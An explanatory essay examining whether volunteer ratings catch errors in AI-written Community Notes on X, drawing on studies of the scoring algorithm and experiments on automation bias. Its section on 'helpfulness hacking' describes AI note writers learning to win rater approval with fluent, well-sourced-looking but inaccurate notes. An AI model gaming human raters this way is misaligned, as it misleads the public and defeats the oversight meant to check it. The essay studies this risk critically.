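# Are human ratings still a real check on the accuracy of AI-written Community Notes?

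## How does a machine-written note get rated and shown?

Community Notes is a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate those corrections. X shows a note publicly under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, it took its present name and first showed notes publicly under posts in November 2022. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since copied the approach.

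Until 2025 only human contributors could submit notes. On 1 July of that year X announced that computer programs could submit them too, with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). "In charge" refers to rating, which X reserves for people. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a paper by X staff and academics, defends this arrangement by arguing that public trust in a note comes from who evaluates it, not who drafted it. That argument depends on raters checking what a note claims. If they tend to accept text that reads well and cites sources, their approval is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

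### From a doubtful post to a proposed note

Any user can request a Community Note on a post they doubt, and X also counts indirect signals, such as a reply asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how X sorts these posts into four feeds for programs to read. Everyone who wrote the paper works on the programme, so this is X's account of its own system, though X publishes the notes and ratings behind it. In June 2026 the smallest feed carried about 430 posts a day, each with several explicit requests. The largest carried about 24,000, and one indirect signal was enough to put a post there. Posts take time to collect more requests, so the median post was about ten hours old in the smallest feed and about three in the largest.

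An AI writer is a program that reads these feeds, drafts notes and submits them, using X's AI Note Writer API. X admitted the first one on 2 September 2025. Academics, hobbyists and journalists run some of them. X's Community Notes team runs the largest, the Community Writer, which has to meet the same conditions as the others. According to X's developer documentation, each submission includes a text of up to 280 characters with a link to a source, and a label for why the post is misleading.

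Humans and programs earn the right to write in different ways. New human contributors must first rate other people's notes, and X lets them write once their ratings have matched the eventual consensus often enough. An AI writer never rates anything. It drafts notes in a test mode, where no rater sees them, until its 50 most recent drafts pass three automated checks:

- At least 95% of the notes must contain links that resolve, meaning that the web server answers with the code for "page found".
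- A classifier trained on earlier human notes and ratings must clear at least 98% of the notes of harassment and abuse.
- A small language model named ClaimOpinion scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the drafts must score above the bottom fifth of notes that raters have approved in the past, and no more than 30% may fall below the bottom twentieth.

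The link check tests whether the server responds and does not read the article, so a draft that misreports a Reuters article passes as easily as an accurate one. ClaimOpinion does not check the draft against the article either, because X trained it on earlier notes to predict raters' tags and verdicts.

The checks also stop few of the writers that persist. Miller and colleagues count 65 accounts that began the process, 13 of which never submitted the required 50 drafts. Of the other 52, 47 passed and five failed, all five on ClaimOpinion. Fifteen of the 47 that passed never published a note.

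Operators may add checks of their own. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes an AI writer that covers only US politics and skips most posts it sees. It writes no note when the fact-check it finds covers a related claim but not the one in the post. It also discards any draft containing a web address that the language model typed itself, a rule Mahadevan added after an earlier version invented material. The Community Writer compares screenshots of the cited pages with the post when the post has pictures or video. X does not require other operators to make any of these checks.

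After admission, an AI writer's daily allowance depends on how raters judge its notes. X subtracts the number of notes that raters turned down from the number they approved, then divides by the total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers would find 20% hard to reach. In June 2026, raters approved 10.4% of their notes and turned down 9.0%, counting only notes that had a verdict or at least ten ratings.

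### What the rater sees and marks

Human and machine-written notes enter the same pool and follow the same rules. The difference raters see is a line of purple text, on the rating form and the note's detail page, that identifies the note as AI-generated. Li and Bakker (2026), who ran their own AI writer on X for three months, call the labelling clear in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Raters who take a machine's claims on trust can therefore see that a machine wrote them.

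A rater marks a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm converts the mark to 1, 0.5 or 0. The rater can also select tags to give reasons. Unfavourable tags include "Incorrect information", "Sources do not support note" and "Argumentative or biased language", along with tags for notes that miss key points or that the post did not need. Favourable tags credit a note for clarity, good sources, neutral language or a direct answer to the claim. Accuracy appears only among these optional tags, so a rater can submit the form without saying whether the note is accurate.

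X publishes every rating under a coded identity. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) shows a record from 31 December 2024 that consists of the rater's code, the time, the mark, and a zero or one for each tag.

### How the algorithm turns marks into a score

The first scoring rule was a simple majority rule with a high bar. X showed a note if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, recount. Contributors tended to reward notes from their own political side, so a sufficiently lopsided group of raters could carry a note alone. On 28 February 2022 X replaced the rule with the bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people whose past ratings diverge. At its core is a formula that predicts the mark a given rater will give a given note:

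r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- r is the predicted mark that rater u gives note n.
- μ is the general tendency of all raters to mark notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this particular rater.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint. When both lie on the same side of zero their product is positive, and the formula predicts a higher mark.
- i_n is the part of the note's reception that none of the other terms explains. This is its helpfulness score.

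The algorithm infers the viewpoint scale from patterns of agreement in past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. Li and Bakker report that the scale lines up closely with left and right in practice. Bertani and colleagues warn against reading it as a direct measure of ideology, because it may also pick up other kinds of disagreement.

The algorithm chooses all these values together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the ratings people gave, while penalizing large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports a penalty rate of 0.15 on the single-number terms such as i_n, five times the rate on the viewpoint terms. The algorithm therefore explains ratings by viewpoint rather than helpfulness wherever the data allow, because doing so incurs a smaller penalty.

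An invented example shows the effect. Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (so i_u is 0), and each rater is at either −1 or +1 on the viewpoint scale. Two notes each get ten ratings, nine of them helpful.

| | Helpful marks from raters at −1 | Helpful marks from raters at +1 | Share helpful | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Note B | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 |

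Without the penalties, the formula has to produce an average of 0.8 in one camp and 1 in the other for Note A. It does this with 0.3 + 0.6 ∓ 0.1, where 0.6 is the note's helpfulness score. For Note B it has to produce 1 and 0, which takes a strong viewpoint term and leaves only 0.2 for helpfulness. Each camp's average counts equally, however many of its members rated the note. The old majority rule would have shown both notes, but the bridging algorithm approves a note at a helpfulness score of 0.40, so it shows only Note A.

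The penalties matter most when one camp doesn't rate a note at all, because they limit how much unanimous praise from the other camp can raise its score. Without Note B's single dissenter, its only raters would be nine people at −1 who all marked it helpful. Their marks alone can't show whether the note is good or just appeals to that camp. Each mark is 0.7 above the baseline of 0.3, and the split with the smallest penalty attributes five-sixths of that gap to viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score is therefore only about 0.12.

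Having few ratings also holds a note's score down. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty pulling i_n towards zero stays the same size however many ratings the note has, while the evidence pushing the other way grows with each rating.

X also decides whose ratings count. A rater must have made at least ten ratings, and a further filter removes raters whose ratings systematically diverge from the group consensus. The filter should help against spam and organised voting, but it could also remove a careful rater who objects to enough notes that most others approve.

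The formula has no term for whether a note is true. An error lowers the score only if raters notice it and mark the note down, and a false note that satisfies both camps scores as well as an accurate one.

### Three statuses

On its help page, X says it will show a note once enough contributors from different points of view have rated it helpful. Each note has one of three statuses. X shows a note to everyone if its status is Currently Rated Helpful. A note that raters have turned down is Currently Rated Not Helpful. Every other note has the status Needs More Ratings and stays out of public view.

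The algorithm can give a verdict once a note has five ratings. In practice, Miller and colleagues report, a note needs at least about ten ratings to be approved and at least about five to be rejected. Notes still waiting for a verdict have the status Needs More Ratings. In June 2026, 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings. Others have plenty of ratings, but all the support comes from one side. The R Street Institute describes a separate rule in the code that holds such notes back even when most of their raters liked them.

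A note can be shown to the public after about ten volunteers rate it helpful, provided they come from both ends of the viewpoint scale. Ten is a small number for a text that millions may read, though approved notes can keep collecting ratings and may lose their status.

### How much of the programme machines now write

The R Street Institute counted 93 notes by AI writers in September 2025, or 0.2% of that month's total. By March 2026 their share was 12.7%, while human output had held roughly steady. Indicator, a news site that follows the programme, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

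Miller and colleagues found that from 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer alone produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of approved ones, and its approved notes drew 55% of all views of approved notes. Its notes received 22% of all ratings. By a rough calculation from these figures, it used about a quarter as many ratings per approved note as everyone else. This doesn't mean its approved notes got a quarter of the scrutiny, because the calculation also counts ratings spent on notes that failed. The Community Writer reduces those ratings by discarding drafts with poor predicted ratings and deleting notes that start badly.

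In the newest figures, which are 28-day averages, X was showing 86% more new approved notes a day on 20 September 2026 than on 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer arrived. The count includes both human and machine-written notes, and Miller and colleagues give no share for AI writers after June.

The June figures exclude collaborative notes, a pilot that X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts the note, raters rate it and may suggest changes in free text, and Grok then decides whether to issue a revised version, which raters rate again. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts by 5 May 2026. Only 1.8% of these versions were approved, compared with 14.1% of ordinary machine-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones.

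Among posts with an approved note in June 2026, 42% had no note from a human writer and 30% had none from an AI writer. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI-written note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some of these posts, but the figure could be the same if no human would have written a note on them anyway, or if contributors saw a finished note with links and moved on. In each case, raters had one or more machine-written notes to judge and no human-written note to compare them with.

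## What would make rating a genuine check on accuracy?

X's admission rules do not test an AI writer's notes against the pages they cite, so raters are often the only people who can catch an error before the public sees it. Even if the notes they approve are accurate, raters may not be the reason. An auditor who sampled approved notes would also find nearly all of them correct if raters never opened a link and the AI writers drafted accurate notes.

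Whether raters are the reason published notes are accurate matters when the drafts get worse. That could happen because an operator switches to a weaker model, a story breaks before reliable sources cover it, or someone deliberately writes false notes. Raters would keep stopping errors if they were the reason for the accuracy, but otherwise the errors would be published.

Call a note accurate if its claims are true and its source supports them. Rating is a genuine check on accuracy if raters approve inaccurate notes less often than accurate ones because they have examined them. Three conditions have to hold:

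- Raters look at the evidence. They open the cited page, or they already know enough about the subject to judge the claim.
- Raters can tell an accurate note from an inaccurate one once they have looked.
- The outcome changes when raters object.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A careful rater may read the drug trial a note cites but be unable to tell whether the note reports it correctly. An expert who never opens the link will miss a misquoted figure. Neither can protect readers if X shows the note despite their objections.

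### Why a high accuracy rate proves little

Suppose AI writers submit 1,000 drafts and raters approve 10% of the accurate ones, close to the approval rate for human-written notes in June 2026. The share of approved notes that are accurate then depends on how many drafts were accurate and how often raters approve the inaccurate ones.

| Accurate drafts out of 1,000 | Accurate drafts approved | Inaccurate drafts approved | Share of approved notes that are accurate |
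|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 90% |
| 900 | 90 (10%) | 2 (2%) | 98% |
| 970 | 97 (10%) | 3 (10%) | 97% |

If 90% of drafts are accurate and raters approve 10% of accurate and inaccurate drafts alike, 90% of the approved notes are accurate too, so the raters have added nothing. If they still approve 10% of the accurate drafts but only 2% of the inaccurate ones, about 98% of the approved notes are accurate. The raters are then five times as likely to approve an accurate note as an inaccurate one, and this ratio is their discrimination. In the last case, 97% of the drafts are accurate and the raters don't discriminate at all, so 97% of the approved notes are accurate. An auditor who looked only at approved notes could hardly distinguish this case from the one in which raters stop four-fifths of the errors they would otherwise have let through.

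The odds that an approved note is accurate equal the odds for the drafts multiplied by the raters' discrimination, meaning how many times as likely they are to approve an accurate draft as an inaccurate one. If 900 of 1,000 drafts are accurate, the odds start at 9 to 1. A discrimination of 5 raises them to 45 to 1, and a discrimination of 1 leaves them unchanged. Measuring discrimination therefore requires checking some of the notes that raters did not approve. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of COVID-19 vaccine notes that found 97% entirely accurate, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the accuracy came from the writers or the raters.

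Raters can also favor accurate notes over inaccurate ones without checking the evidence. Among human writers, careless research and careless prose may often go together, so a rater who marks down clumsy notes would stop some errors by accident. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so this accidental protection would disappear, and good results from the years of human-only notes would not carry over. Li and colleagues suggest that the bridging algorithm, which X calibrated on human-written notes, may need adjusting so that polish doesn't outweigh substance.

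### When more raters help

A note needs about ten ratings to be approved. Whether ten raters catch an error that one would miss depends on how many of them check the note and how many objections it takes to block it.

The simplified example in the previous section suggests, as a rough answer to the second point, that about three objections from ten raters are enough to keep a note below the required helpfulness score of 0.40. With the general tendency μ at 0.3, a note needs an average mark of about 0.7 to reach that score. If seven raters mark it helpful and three mark it not helpful, the average is exactly 0.7, and the algorithm's penalties then lower the score to just below 0.40.

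Suppose the note contains an error, and each of the ten raters independently has a 20% chance of spotting it. There is about an 11% chance that nobody spots it, a 27% chance that exactly one rater does, and a 30% chance that exactly two do, which leaves a 32% chance that at least three do. If each rater has only a 5% chance, because most of them skim, the chance that at least three spot it falls to about 1%.

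Collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily fix this, because the score depends on the average mark, not the number of objections. With fifty raters, it takes about fifteen objections to stop the note. If each rater has a 20% chance of spotting the error, the chance of stopping the note is about 6%, compared with 32% with ten raters. If each has a 40% chance, the chance of stopping the note rises from 83% with ten raters to about 95% with fifty. A larger crowd improves the check only when the share of raters who would spot the error exceeds the share of objections needed. Below that point, extra ratings make the error more likely to get through.

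These sums also assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all ten mark a note helpful whenever it sounds neutral and links to a well-known news agency. A false note with both features would get ten helpful marks, and adding more such raters would only add more helpful marks. The bridging algorithm can't correct this, because it discounts approval that comes from one camp, and here both camps use the same cue. The published ratings would show strong agreement between people who usually disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, could produce shared mistakes of this kind.

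X's rules may also push raters towards each other. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied Rating Impact, the score behind X's rule that new human contributors must match the eventual consensus before they can write. X introduced it in September 2022, and marks that miss the consensus lower it. The researchers model the resulting choice as

a = ρ·r* + (1 − ρ)·m

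where r* is what the rater privately thinks of the note, m is the verdict they expect, and a is the rating they give. The weight ρ runs from 0 to 1 and is 1 for a rater who reports their own view exactly. Take a rater who thinks a note is worthless (0) but expects it to be approved (1). If ρ is 0.4, the model predicts a rating of 0.6. This matters for accuracy because a rater who has found an error that nobody else noticed is the one most likely to expect to be outvoted.

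The data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 contributors who were active both before and after 1 October 2022. The correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 before that date to 0.53 after it. The share of all raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The researchers interpret this as minority raters adjusting to the verdict they expected. But people could also have become fairer in judging notes, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time. The incentive should also be weakest for people who only want to rate. The study's main window ends in May 2023, more than two years before the first AI writer, so it provides no direct evidence about AI-written notes.

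### Do objections change the outcome?

This condition has the best evidence of the three. As the arithmetic above suggests, a few unfavourable ratings among the first ten can keep a note from being shown publicly. The Community Writer can withdraw a note even sooner. Miller and colleagues describe a model that checks the ratings on its notes every 60 seconds and deletes those that seem unlikely to be approved. It can do this after three ratings if it is highly confident, and it needs less confidence from five ratings onwards. Deleted notes still count against the Community Writer's daily allowance. Another component compares new drafts with the 100 most recent notes that raters turned down or that the Community Writer deleted because of their ratings, and blocks drafts that repeat an identifiable mistake.

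Raters' objections to a collaborative note can change its text. Grok more readily replaces a note that is rated not helpful, and De and colleagues used a language model to sort raters' free-text suggestions and judge which ones Grok had adopted. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections, added context and criticism of sources, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether the post needed a note. Among 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, helpfulness scores rose most when the suggestion had challenged the main claim of the earlier draft, particularly when it came from a more active contributor. This is the clearest sign in the programme that raters engage with what a note claims, though 285 revisions is a small sample compared with the 19,146 versions in the dataset.

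None of these mechanisms separates an objection to a false claim from an objection to an unwelcome one. The deletion model uses rating tags as well as marks, but X trained it to predict a note's status, not its accuracy. Three hostile raters can therefore get an accurate note taken down, and the model has no basis for deleting a false note that pleases its first raters. De and colleagues' result has a similar limit, because they measured whether raters preferred the revised note, not whether it was more accurate.

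### Why helpful does not mean accurate

A note can be accurate without being helpful. If a post says that burglaries doubled in one city, a note giving the correct national figure is true but doesn't address the claim. Another note might seem helpful because it answers the claim directly, in neutral language, with a link to the city's police statistics, but take its number from the wrong year. A rater who judged clarity, tone, relevance and the reputation of the source would prefer the second note, and would see the error only by opening the linked page.

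Raters are therefore answering a broader question than whether the note is true, and they may not all understand that question in the same way. *Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which advises Meta on content policy, warns that the meaning of "helpful" may vary between places and change in translation.

Better statistics would not close the gap between helpfulness and accuracy. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if all raters report their own views honestly, the algorithm's estimate of a note's helpfulness converges on the true value as the numbers of raters and notes grow. The proof also assumes, among other things, that ratings are missing at random. Even if all these assumptions hold, the algorithm estimates only how helpful people of different viewpoints find the note. Whether that is a good guide to accuracy depends on what raters do before they rate it.

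### Three views of what raters do

**Human raters should judge the notes, and they do it well enough.** Li and colleagues argue this in defending X's decision to let AI write notes but not rate them. They expect human writers to keep covering what the models miss, such as breaking news and niche subjects. Raters' judgments also serve as training data, so the models learn what people of different viewpoints find helpful.

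They argue that a diverse community is entitled to decide what context its members see, and that people trust the notes for this reason. This could be true even if raters made many mistakes. They also argue that competition for raters' approval will bring the best notes to the top, which is true only if raters can recognise them.

Raters must be able to tell good notes from bad, and there is evidence that ordinary people can. The Oversight Board cites research in which the combined judgments of laypeople came close to the accuracy of professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) criticizes the system but also cites studies in which the ratings of politically balanced groups correlated strongly with those of professionals. This evidence doesn't establish that volunteers on X take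 the same care over a polished note with a link attached.

Miller and colleagues go further and say that raters' marks demonstrate the usefulness of AI-written notes. That is fair if "useful" means whatever raters find helpful, but using the marks as evidence of accuracy would be circular, because their reliability is in doubt. Low approval rates don't show that raters are checking accuracy either, since raters who approve few notes may still approve inaccurate ones. In Li and Bakker's field test, raters approved 13.07% of the AI writer's notes and 18.02% of the human-written ones. The gap might reflect suspicion of machine text, but the AI writer also submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which holds scores down.

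**Raters may be persuaded by notes that are wrong.** Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking" in the same paper. If raters sometimes score inaccurate notes as helpful, training a language model to earn high helpfulness scores can favour notes that sound neutral and well supported over notes that are correct. Li and colleagues expect the risk to grow as models improve, because a capable model could assemble impressive evidence for almost any claim and raters would find the flaws harder to see.

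Rating could make the published notes less accurate than a random selection of drafts. In the earlier example of 900 accurate and 100 inaccurate drafts, raters might approve 10% of the accurate ones but 15% of the inaccurate ones, because a false note can say whatever is most convincing. If so, they would approve 90 accurate notes and 15 inaccurate ones. About 86% of approved notes would then be accurate, compared with about 90% if X showed drafts at random.

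Li and colleagues present this only as a possibility, but they propose AI tools to help raters audit a note's claims, partly to stop people from rating a note on its surface persuasiveness alone. The other risks they describe would also weaken the check. If AI writers flood the system with notes, raters will have less time for each one. If the notes converge on a single inoffensive style, raters will lose the variety that might have made them stop and compare. And if human contributors lose interest because machines write most of the notes, the pool of writers will shrink, and perhaps the pool of raters too.

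**Rating tests agreement across viewpoints, not accuracy.** Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who analysed 1.9 million notes, argue that the bridging algorithm relies on consensus rather than factuality, so a correct note on a divisive subject will often fail to win approval. They add that X controls how often this happens by setting the approval threshold and the strength of the penalties. Alimohammadi and colleagues similarly say that rewarding raters for matching the consensus assumes that consensus is a good proxy for truth. The Oversight Board says this assumption requires diverse, independent contributors who rate in good faith, and expects it to fail where organised networks can control many accounts. Shared cues could also undermine independence without any organisation or bad faith.

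*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by someone who runs an AI writer covering US elections, reports that raters often marked down well-established facts that were awkward for their own political side, and sometimes complained that the note was only expressing an opinion.

Agreement between opposed camps is still some evidence of accuracy. A person who dislikes a note's conclusion has a motive to open the link and look for a mistake, so if such people approve the note, they may have checked it and found none. This reasoning is most convincing for notes about partisan disputes. If a note says that a video of an animal is AI-generated, neither camp has a special reason to check, and both may approve it because it sounds right.

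Partisan hostility can also keep accurate notes from the public while barely changing the accuracy of the notes that are approved. Suppose raters see 900 accurate drafts and 100 inaccurate ones. They approve 2% of the inaccurate drafts, but dislike of the subject halves their approval of accurate ones, from 10% to 5%. Their discrimination, the ratio of the two approval rates, falls from 5 to 2.5. They approve 47 notes, of which 45 (96%) are accurate, but without the hostility the public would have seen 90 accurate notes.

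## Do people catch errors in fluent machine-written text?

Long before language models, researchers studied how pilots and other operators of automated equipment miss machines' errors. More recent experiments are much closer to Community Notes, because people judge claims while seeing an AI's fact-check. The participants were mostly students and paid survey-takers, not X's raters, which limits how far the results apply.

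### Automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from research in the 1990s on pilots in highly automated cockpits. Pilots make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem the aid did not flag, such as a fuel leak. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises this research, also distinguishes over-reliance on automation from neglect of it, which often follows a run of false alarms. Reliance is appropriate when a person's trust matches the aid's actual reliability.

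Raters can make both errors. A rater who approves a note that misquotes a police statistic makes an error of commission. If a note correctly dates an old video but doesn't mention its doctored sound, a rater who approves it because it drew attention only to the date makes an error of omission.

People are most likely to accept a machine's output without checking it independently when they have a lot to attend to, according to research reviewed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). X's raters set their own pace, but they don't control how many notes are waiting. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that more AI note writing requires more of volunteers' time and attention.

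People may also follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or trust the system's judgement more than their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions, and they were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they held favourable attitudes to AI. On X, finding out that a note is wrong takes extra effort, although marking it unhelpful takes no more clicks than marking it helpful.

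The same report says that automation bias varies with accountability. Someone who expects to defend a decision has a reason to check it first. X's raters use aliases, and X compares their ratings with the eventual consensus, so a rater who approves a false note along with everyone else faces no penalty.

A rater has to judge the note itself, whereas a pilot uses a warning system to judge an engine. In practice the two tasks overlap, because raters who know little about a subject have to form a view of the post's claim to tell whether the note is right, and the note is the quickest help available for judging the claim. Most of the experiments below test this step, where a person accepts or resists a machine's verdict on a claim.

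### Why polished text seems true

Polished writing can mislead readers even when they don't know a machine wrote it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) uses a psychological theory, the Heuristic-Systematic Model, to explain how people process fact-checks. According to this theory, people either work through a message's content or judge it by easy-to-read cues, depending on how much effort the content takes and how sure they need to be. In a 280-character note, those cues might be a neutral tone, a precise figure and the name of a respected website. A language model can produce all of these even when the cited source contradicts the note's claim.

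Fluent explanations also make AI advice seem more credible, perhaps partly because a smooth explanation feels like understanding. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites a 2022 review of about 60 studies that found people tend to adopt such advice without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* refers to recent work in which people with fluent AI assistance reported high understanding but learned the least. Readers who think they understand a note have little reason to open its source.

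Citations can raise trust even when they don't support the answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model answered people's questions with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, while others were taken at random from earlier users' questions. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they had checked the citations. Every machine-written note on X has to include a link, so the presence of a link can't help raters tell accurate notes from inaccurate ones, but it may raise their trust in both.

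### Experiments with AI fact-checks

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and much-cited experiment in which 80 paid online workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool one another. Sixteen people saw only the claims. The others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), both, or two opposing ChatGPT explanations. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

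| What participants saw | Correct answers when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people did about equally well with the explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%), but they took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

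These figures give a rough measure of discrimination, the ratio introduced in the previous section. People who read the explanation agreed with ChatGPT 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.3. The judgments of people who saw only the claim matched ChatGPT's 61% and 51% of the time, a ratio of 1.2. Reading the explanation made people much more likely to agree with ChatGPT but hardly better at telling when it was right. For people who read only the Wikipedia passages, the ratio was about 1.7.

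Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked for their reasons, they commonly wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would make the most helpful clue rarer.

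In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues ran a larger experiment, again with GPT-3.5. They showed 40 real political headlines, half true and half false, to a representative US sample of 2,159 people. Some people saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose to see them, some saw fact-checks by humans, and a control group saw none. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

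The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's fact-checks was −4.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it gave no clear verdict.

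The overall result does not show that people ignored ChatGPT, because following an aid that was right about half the time would not have improved anyone's discernment. ChatGPT gave no clear verdict on 13 of the 20 true headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% when such answers count as wrong.

He and colleagues repeated the exercise with a much stronger system, GPT-5.1 with live web search, which opened with a verdict and was told to cite at least three sources. Their 705 US participants rated their trust in political headlines, discussed each one with the chatbot and then rated it again. Trust rose for true headlines and fell for false ones, but wrong and inconclusive answers also shifted it. Asking the same question twice may have encouraged people to change their ratings, so the size of the shifts is less certain than their direction.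 In all three experiments, people's judgements moved with the machine's verdict, including when it was wrong, so their accuracy depended heavily on the machine's.

In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people relied less on an always-wrong AI assistant than on an always-right one only when they were told the correct answers. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth showed how much people relied on it after that. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong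 one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

Raters on X are closer to the group without feedback. They find out whether other raters approved a note, but not whether it was accurate, so a rater who approves a persuasive false note will usually see that rating confirmed.

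What people see alongside an AI answer also affects how well they catch its errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people missed more errors when they were given a second AI explanation than when they had the source documents or passages. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant on questions where the model had low confidence. Showing them the evidence and search results without the assistant's judgement was the only form of assistance that helped when the assistant was right and did not hurt when it was wrong.

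*Show me the evidence* (2026) is a partial exception. It tested explanations of an AI's fact-checking verdicts that extracted the relevant parts of the evidence and showed how each part related to the verdict. People who read these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. The paper suggests that such explanations may make inconsistencies easier to spot, but warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive. A Community Note has little room for this kind of explanation, and usually just states a conclusion and links to the evidence.

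Checking can also go wrong. Many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, say they check AI output, but their reports don't prove that they catch the errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot. Some still accepted answers without checking them, and some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. A rater who asks Grok about a collaborative note would be doing the same thing, because Grok drafted the note.

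### What the health-note study shows about fluency

The experiments above concern people's reactions to AI text in general, but Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Beyond the Crowd* that Community Notes raters themselves frequently confuse stylistic fluency with factual accuracy. The researchers collected 30,791 English-language health notes that X had published by 4 August 2025, before the first AI writer arrived. Most (87.9%) never received a verdict. From the 3,713 that did, they took the 634 rejected notes with valid links to evidence and an equal number of approved notes, 1,268 in all.

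GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, then judged whether the pages each note cited contained anything relevant to the post and, if so, whether the note distorted them. Notes that passed both checks went to a smaller model that Wu and colleagues had trained on raters' verdicts to predict whether a note was helpful.

| Notes that passed | Approved by raters | Rejected by raters |
|---|---|---|
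| Relevance check | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Relevance and source checks | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| All three checks | 73.2% | 5.5% |

By these figures, about a quarter of the approved notes failed a check on their sources. Of those, 68 cited nothing relevant, and 89 cited relevant pages but misrepresented them. Two experts read those 89 and found unsupported claims, misreadings of the sources, and conclusions broader than the evidence. Wu and colleagues infer that raters reward fluent writing over factual rigour.

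The study can't show whether fluent writing led raters to approve faulty notes, because it didn't measure fluency or compare well-written and clumsy notes of equal accuracy. Raters could have approved the faulty notes because they agreed with them, trusted the linked website or already knew that the post was false. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition. Raters approved a note whose link led to a general page on heart disease that did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. The citation was bad, but a rater who recognised the claim as absurd might still have had a sound reason to approve the note.

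The figure of one in four may also be too high, because GPT-4.1 received only one passage from each source. The system selected each passage of 512 tokens, a few hundred words, for its similarity to the post. An accurate note could fail if the sentence that supported it was elsewhere on the page.

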